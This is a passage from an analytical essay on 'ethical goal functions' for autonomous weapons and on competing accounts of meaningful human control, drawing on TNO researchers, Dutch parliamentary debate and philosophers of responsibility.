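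The resulting function predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions in data held back from the fitting, compared with 50% for guessing, so a goal function can partly capture the pattern in participants' choices. Some of the errors were due to participants disagreeing with each other, which meant no single function could match all of them. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues compared this to democracy, which also has to work despite lasting disagreement about values.

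Of the participants, 19% thought the six features fully defined how a car should decide, while 48% answered "maybe" and 33% "no". Many also thought it ethically problematic to favour the young over the old, yet age clearly influenced their choices. A legislature would have to decide whether the goal function should follow the principles people state or the preferences their choices reveal. Asking people directly is also difficult because, as Heijnen and colleagues noted, moral judgements are often implicit and hard to put into words.

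The most important rule in the function is that if one action threatens serious injury or death and the other at most a minor injury, the function always picks the second, whatever the other features. The researchers based this rule on a pilot study with ten people, not on the fitted weights. No question in the main experiment offered that choice, because they expected physical harm to outweigh every other feature. The rule is plausible for cars, but it would make little sense for a weapon, whose mission may be to cause serious harm to some people to protect others.

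A separate study, *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tested a ranking-based voting method for combining people's values, using data from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about unavoidable car crashes. The method worked well on average, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers had formulated the ethical principles. The people who word the options in a goal function may therefore influence the outcome as much as the voters do.

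Gros and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept. Their next step is to show people the function's decisions, along with the reasons, and ask whether they find the decisions acceptable. For weapons, researchers would have to start again with different features and participants.

### Goals in systems that learn

Even a perfect goal function controls a machine only if the machine acts on it. The proposal assumes that people can set the "what" separately from the "how". In 2022 Aliman and Kester clarified that they assumed this only for some AI architectures. Their examples were deep-learning systems and hybrid systems that plan by comparing utilities.

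The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes between designing a system for any goal and switching its goal while it is running. Switching is easy in a system with separate parts, where a model of the world predicts the results of each action, a reward function ranks those results, and a planner picks the best action. Many learned systems lack this separation. Training builds the goal into the same numerical weights that produce the actions, so a system trained for one reward may perform very badly if its owners want another. Such a system has no separate goal function for a legislature to inspect or a commander to replace.

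Engineers build such systems because a trained system has done most of its computation in advance, while a planner must work out every step from scratch. The system that Elands and colleagues described is a planner, so it can keep its goals separate if its owners accept the extra computation. Owners will be under the most pressure to give up that separation where decisions must be fastest, as in defence against missiles, and speed is one of the main arguments for autonomous weapons.

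Merging the goal with the behaviour also makes values harder to revise. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, a system trained from start to finish on one reward learns only what matters for that reward, and its owners cannot recover what it ignored. Suppose the first version of an ethical goal function gave no weight to damage to farmland. A system trained on it might never learn to recognise crops, so if a legislature later decided to protect farmland, the system would need retraining, not just a new weight. The regular revisions that augmented utilitarianism depends on would be slow and expensive.

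Testing also matters more for learned systems, because an examiner can read the weights in a planner's goal function but has to infer a learned system's goals largely from its behavior. A weapon controlled by such a system could pass the manufacturer's tests that Elands and colleagues required and still act badly in a situation the tests didn't cover.

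## Whether a human must judge each attack

Tests cannot cover every situation a weapon may face, so many critics want a person to judge each attack shortly before it happens. Others accept control that comes earlier or that many people share, and try to work out when such control is enough. The proposal by Kester and colleagues conflicts with the critics' demand less than it seems to, and it meets some of the second group's conditions.

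### Control over individual attacks

The campaign group Article 36 demanded human control over individual attacks. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) cites Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, who hold that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

The best argument for this requirement is that a lawful attack can become unlawful at the last moment. A soldier may surrender, or a school bus may stop beside the target. An operator who looks at the scene just before firing can respond to such a change even if nobody anticipated it.

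Salima Belhaj, a D66 member of the Dutch parliament, argued in initiative note 35848, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (2021), that only people have moral agency, the capacity to make responsible moral choices, so a person must take the final decision to use force. In written answers, the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2021), she called it fundamentally unacceptable to delegate the use of force to a machine, however advanced. In one of her examples, a drone pilot at the Leeuwarden air base hears that enemy informants are warning their leaders and must be eliminated as soon as possible. The live images then show that the informants are a young mother and her child.

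But Belhaj did not demand that a person approve every target. The note accepts the Goalkeeper, whose sensors determine when and where it fires, because its users can limit the time, the area and the type of target, and so control its effects. In the written answers, she declined to put the SGR-A1, an armed South Korean border robot with an autonomous mode, among the weapons to ban, though it worried her more than the Goalkeeper because an army might use it for longer and in a less orderly zone. For Belhaj, then, an "attack" can be a whole operation with set limits, which a commander can judge before it starts.

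Kester and colleagues could accept all of that. They disagree with Belhaj about who should weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the law's proportionality rule requires. Belhaj let software estimate the damage but reserved the weighing for people, while conceding that no legal rule expressly does so. A Goalkeeper on the open sea rarely has to make that comparison, but a system with a goal function makes it whenever it ranks plans that pose different risks to civilians.

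Kester and colleagues can reply that people chose the weights, so the machine only applies a human judgement. This is convincing when the case resembles ones those people had in mind. But the pilot in Leeuwarden may also start to doubt whether the mother is an informant at all, and the weight a machine gives to civilian harm would not lead it to the same doubt.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that putting a person in the loop is enough. An operator may be able to press a button but know too little to use it well, or may press it by reflex when a light goes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that people tend to passively accept what an automated system proposes.

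Their alternative comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action if it results from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. A phobia can prevent that response. Someone afraid to leave the house may see that a stranger outside needs help but be unable to go out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

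The first, tracking, requires the system to respond reliably to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If children are at the target, the system has to register them, and if they leave, it has to register that too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised soldiers by an incidental feature of its training photographs would fail in the same way, however good its goal function.

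The condition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. A system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of its designers or of legislators. This suits Kester's proposal well, since the legislature's values bind the commander under it. People can also read the weights and question the system about hypothetical scenarios, which helps meet the further requirement that its responsiveness be verifiable. But the function can only track reasons that somebody included in it.

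Another difficulty with turning reasons into numbers is that it assumes all reasons are fully comparable. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) points out that reasons often make neither of two options better, even though the options are not equal. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find neither better. Yet the two are not exactly equal, because a slightly higher salary in law would not be enough to make law the better choice.

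Kozlovski was discussing a different proposal, but a weighted sum relies on the same assumption. Suppose one plan endangers two bystanders and scores 70.1, while another endangers a hospital's power supply and scores 70.0. The machine picks the first plan as if there were decisive reasons for it. Designers could make the system refer close scores to a commander, but a commander would then have to be available during the mission.

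The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it. That person may have acted long before an attack. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink. Similarly, a commander could meet the condition by learning how a goal function behaves before launching the mission.

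Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found a precedent in aviation. In split-second emergencies, pilots defer by default to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, though they can override it, and policies state when they should. Pilots must check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. They rely on engineers and inspectors for this, so one of those people may be responsible for an accident instead of the pilot. The example supports exercising control in advance, but aviation is an easier case than war, where an enemy is trying to deceive the system.

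Kester has since accepted both conditions. In 2024, Heijnen, Kester and colleagues presented their feedback loop as a way to build tracking and tracing into the design of military systems.

### Control across the targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof looks for human control in the whole military targeting process, to which many people contribute, not just in the last person to act. For example, a pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto a building that planners chose days earlier. The pilot never sees the target, yet few people would call the bomb a killer robot. The analysts, lawyers and commanders who prepared the attack did most of the judging. Requiring the pilot to judge it again would prohibit much ordinary bombing or rely on someone who knows less than the planners did.

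Both sides of the Dutch debate have used Ekelhof's work. In 2019 Elands and colleagues cited one of Ekelhof's articles when questioning whether present operations are under meaningful human control. Belhaj used the same article to warn that people can lose control over crucial actions if they hand tasks to machines without thinking through the division of work. She asked the government to list the targeting steps that a person must carry out, and to forbid the use of weapons that do not meet that requirement.

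An example from Heijnen and colleagues fits Ekelhof's account. Attackers repeatedly drive cars full of explosives at the gate of a military base in a city. The armed forces decide to use rapid-fire guns, the base commander authorises their use in a marked zone, and a guard orders them to fire at a particular vehicle. The armed forces, the commander and the guard each make part of the moral decision. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on military teams of people and machines, likewise says that several actors exercise control, both beforehand and in real time.

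Kester and colleagues share Ekelhof's view that control is spread over many people and begins long before an attack. Unlike Ekelhof, they want those people to express their judgements as a function that the machine can calculate. Ekelhof's approach describes military practice better than a demand for near-time decisions does, but many people can each contribute without together having enough control. Someone still has to say which contributions are indispensable, as Belhaj asked the government to do.

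### Control that varies with the weapon and setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that the right level of human control depends on the weapon and on where an army uses it. At every level, people must be able to prevent indiscriminate attacks, people must be legally responsible for what happens, and moral agents must make the decisions that affect people's lives. They would apply the strictest levels by default, because nobody can yet predict the behaviour of autonomous weapons well, but would let states agree on a list of exceptions.

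This is why a person can reasonably accept a Goalkeeper at sea and reject a similar weapon in a market square. Belhaj took a comparable view in the Tweede Kamer answers, where she said that operations in densely populated areas need tighter limits on time and space than those in sparsely populated ones.

A goal function could operate within one of these exceptions. The disagreement is over the default. In 2019 Elands and colleagues wanted an ethical goal function that would preferably apply to any type of military operation. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, a function's success against missiles would not make it permissible to use in a city, and states would have to agree on that use separately.

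### TNO's "human before the loop"

TNO later narrowed its claim in two papers that Kester did not co-write. In *Towards Digital Life*, Werkhoven (2022) wrote that in many situations people can keep control by staying in the loop. Werkhoven reserved "human before the loop" for essential, high-risk uses in which people have too little time to think or cannot communicate properly with the machine. In those cases, people give the machine a moral code in advance and have it account for its actions afterwards. Werkhoven expected that some situations in defence would eventually need fully autonomous decisions, but only under strict conditions, and called this the most far-reaching form of meaningful human control.

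Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven wrote the second paper, *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023), for an international summit on military AI. They gave saturation attacks, which send in more weapons at once than a defender can handle, as a case where keeping a human in the loop may be impossible. They proposed that a team of lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and others assess each system for a specific use. Simple rules may be enough for a predictable system such as the Goalkeeper. For complex situations with little time, the team may choose an explicit mathematical "harm model" after comparing the risk that the model misses some values with the harm of not using AI. No institution yet existed to judge whether such a team represented everyone it should.

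They illustrated the idea with a scenario about UN troops in a country at civil war. Villagers fleeing from insurgents are walking towards the troops' compound when its radar detects dozens of small drones carrying grenades. If the troops shoot down a drone above the refugees, its grenade may kill them. The commander therefore launches a drone of her own to watch the scene and attacks only the hostile drones that are clear of the refugees.

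Then she loses the picture. She can keep firing and risk hitting refugees, cease fire and let the drones attack the compound, where her troops have armoured shelters, or switch the counter-drone system to fully automatic. The system still receives data from her drone and is built not to attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. Ceasing fire looks safest for the refugees until the first of them reach the compound, where they cannot find shelter immediately. She switches the system to automatic, which works for a while.

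New arrivals then report that the insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in the village. Elands and colleagues leave open whether she should stop countering the attack and send her drone to look, but they say that if the goal function and the system's model of the world do not cover a situation, the operator must take over and decide whether to continue.

The commander is much more involved here than the phrase "before the loop" suggests. She judges this particular attack, compares the options and picks the moment to hand over control, which would satisfy many of the critics. The duty to take over is harder to fulfil. She switched to automatic because she could no longer see the refugees, so if she takes control back she may have to choose between firing without seeing them and not firing at all. She also has to realise that the function no longer fits the situation. A system with no category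 for rocket artillery would carry on as before, and in the scenario she learns of the artillery from the refugees.

### Whether advance judgement is judgement about this attack

Those who favour advance judgement point out that people decide badly under fire. In 2019 Elands and colleagues argued that time pressure and the fog of war lead to biased decisions, and that moral pressure can make commanders over-cautious. Werkhoven mentions more than 200 biases demonstrated in human thinking, and considers them almost impossible to unlearn. A legislature can take months over the same moral question, hear objections and correct its answer.

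People who seem over-cautious may have noticed something the plan left out. A system whose goal function gave great weight to children's lives might hold fire in the Leeuwarden case too, without the risk of panic. But it could hold fire only if the people who wrote the goal function had thought of children and its sensors recognised one. The pilot can also question the order.

The legislature may set the values years before an attack, while the commander may activate the system only minutes before it. When missiles are approaching a ship at sea, very little that is morally relevant can change in those minutes, so activating the defence is a judgement about that attack in any reasonable sense. But a drone that searches a city for hours may come across scenes its commander never imagined. The launch is hard to see as a judgement about each scene, even if the legislature chose its values carefully.

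This creates a problem for the goal function. Elands and colleagues wrote in 2023 that simple rules may suffice where events are predictable, and that explicit harm models are for complex situations. The models are therefore most useful where advance judgement is hardest to defend. Supporters can answer that the alternative may be to leave people undefended, as at the compound. That is a good argument for limited use against incoming drones or missiles, but a poor one for an offensive mission that a commander could postpone until someone can watch the target.

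### Who answers for a mistake

Belhaj wanted autonomous weapons to record data so that people could find out why one had failed. Dividing the work among the legislature, the commander and the manufacturer should help investigators in a similar way.

Whether this closes the responsibility gap depends on the kind of responsibility. Kozlovski distinguishes between being answerable for an action, when you can explain and justify it, and being accountable, when others can fairly blame or praise you for it. A manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of an opaque and secretly biased program can only repeat its recommendation. A commander who can inspect the goal function and the reasons for the system's decisions is much better able to explain and justify an attack.

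Blame is harder to assign. Suppose the legislature chose reasonable weights, the commander's mission complied with them and the manufacturer's product passed every test, but the system still mistook a family for a group of fighters, an error that everyone knew would occasionally happen. Each party's actions are on record, but none of them did anything wrong. If the weights were the problem, the fault would lie with the legislature, and courts do not normally punish members of parliament for their votes. Dividing the work among these parties therefore cannot guarantee that someone will be to blame for a mistake. Ordinary weapons also cause accidents for which nobody is to blame, so this gap is not by itself a reason to reject goal functions.

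A state also cannot solve the problem just by naming a responsible person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant knowledge and control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court. Writing about a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018, Kozlovski likewise argues that declaring the safety driver responsible is not enough unless the driver has suitable training and the system makes it feasible to act.

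For a commander, that means being free to use the veto. In January 2019, TNO told parliament that people could still intervene if they accounted for doing so. That June, Elands and colleagues published a stricter rule. It discourages commanders from using the veto because it treats intervening against the plan as disregarding the legislature's limits.

Strict treatment makes sense for an officer who overrides the system to attack. It is harder to justify for one who halts an attack, although holding fire can also lead to deaths, as it might have at the compound.

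The duty to take over, added in 2023, makes the officer's position worse. Officers may learn only afterwards whether the function covered a situation. They disregard the legislature if they take over in a situation it covered, and neglect a duty if they fail to take over in one it did not. Armed forces could follow aviation in writing down in advance when an override is justified. They could also protect officers who halt an attack in good faith, and require reasons for approving a plan as well as for rejecting it. Commanders would then have less to fear from using the veto, though in a saturation attack they would still have almost no time to use it.
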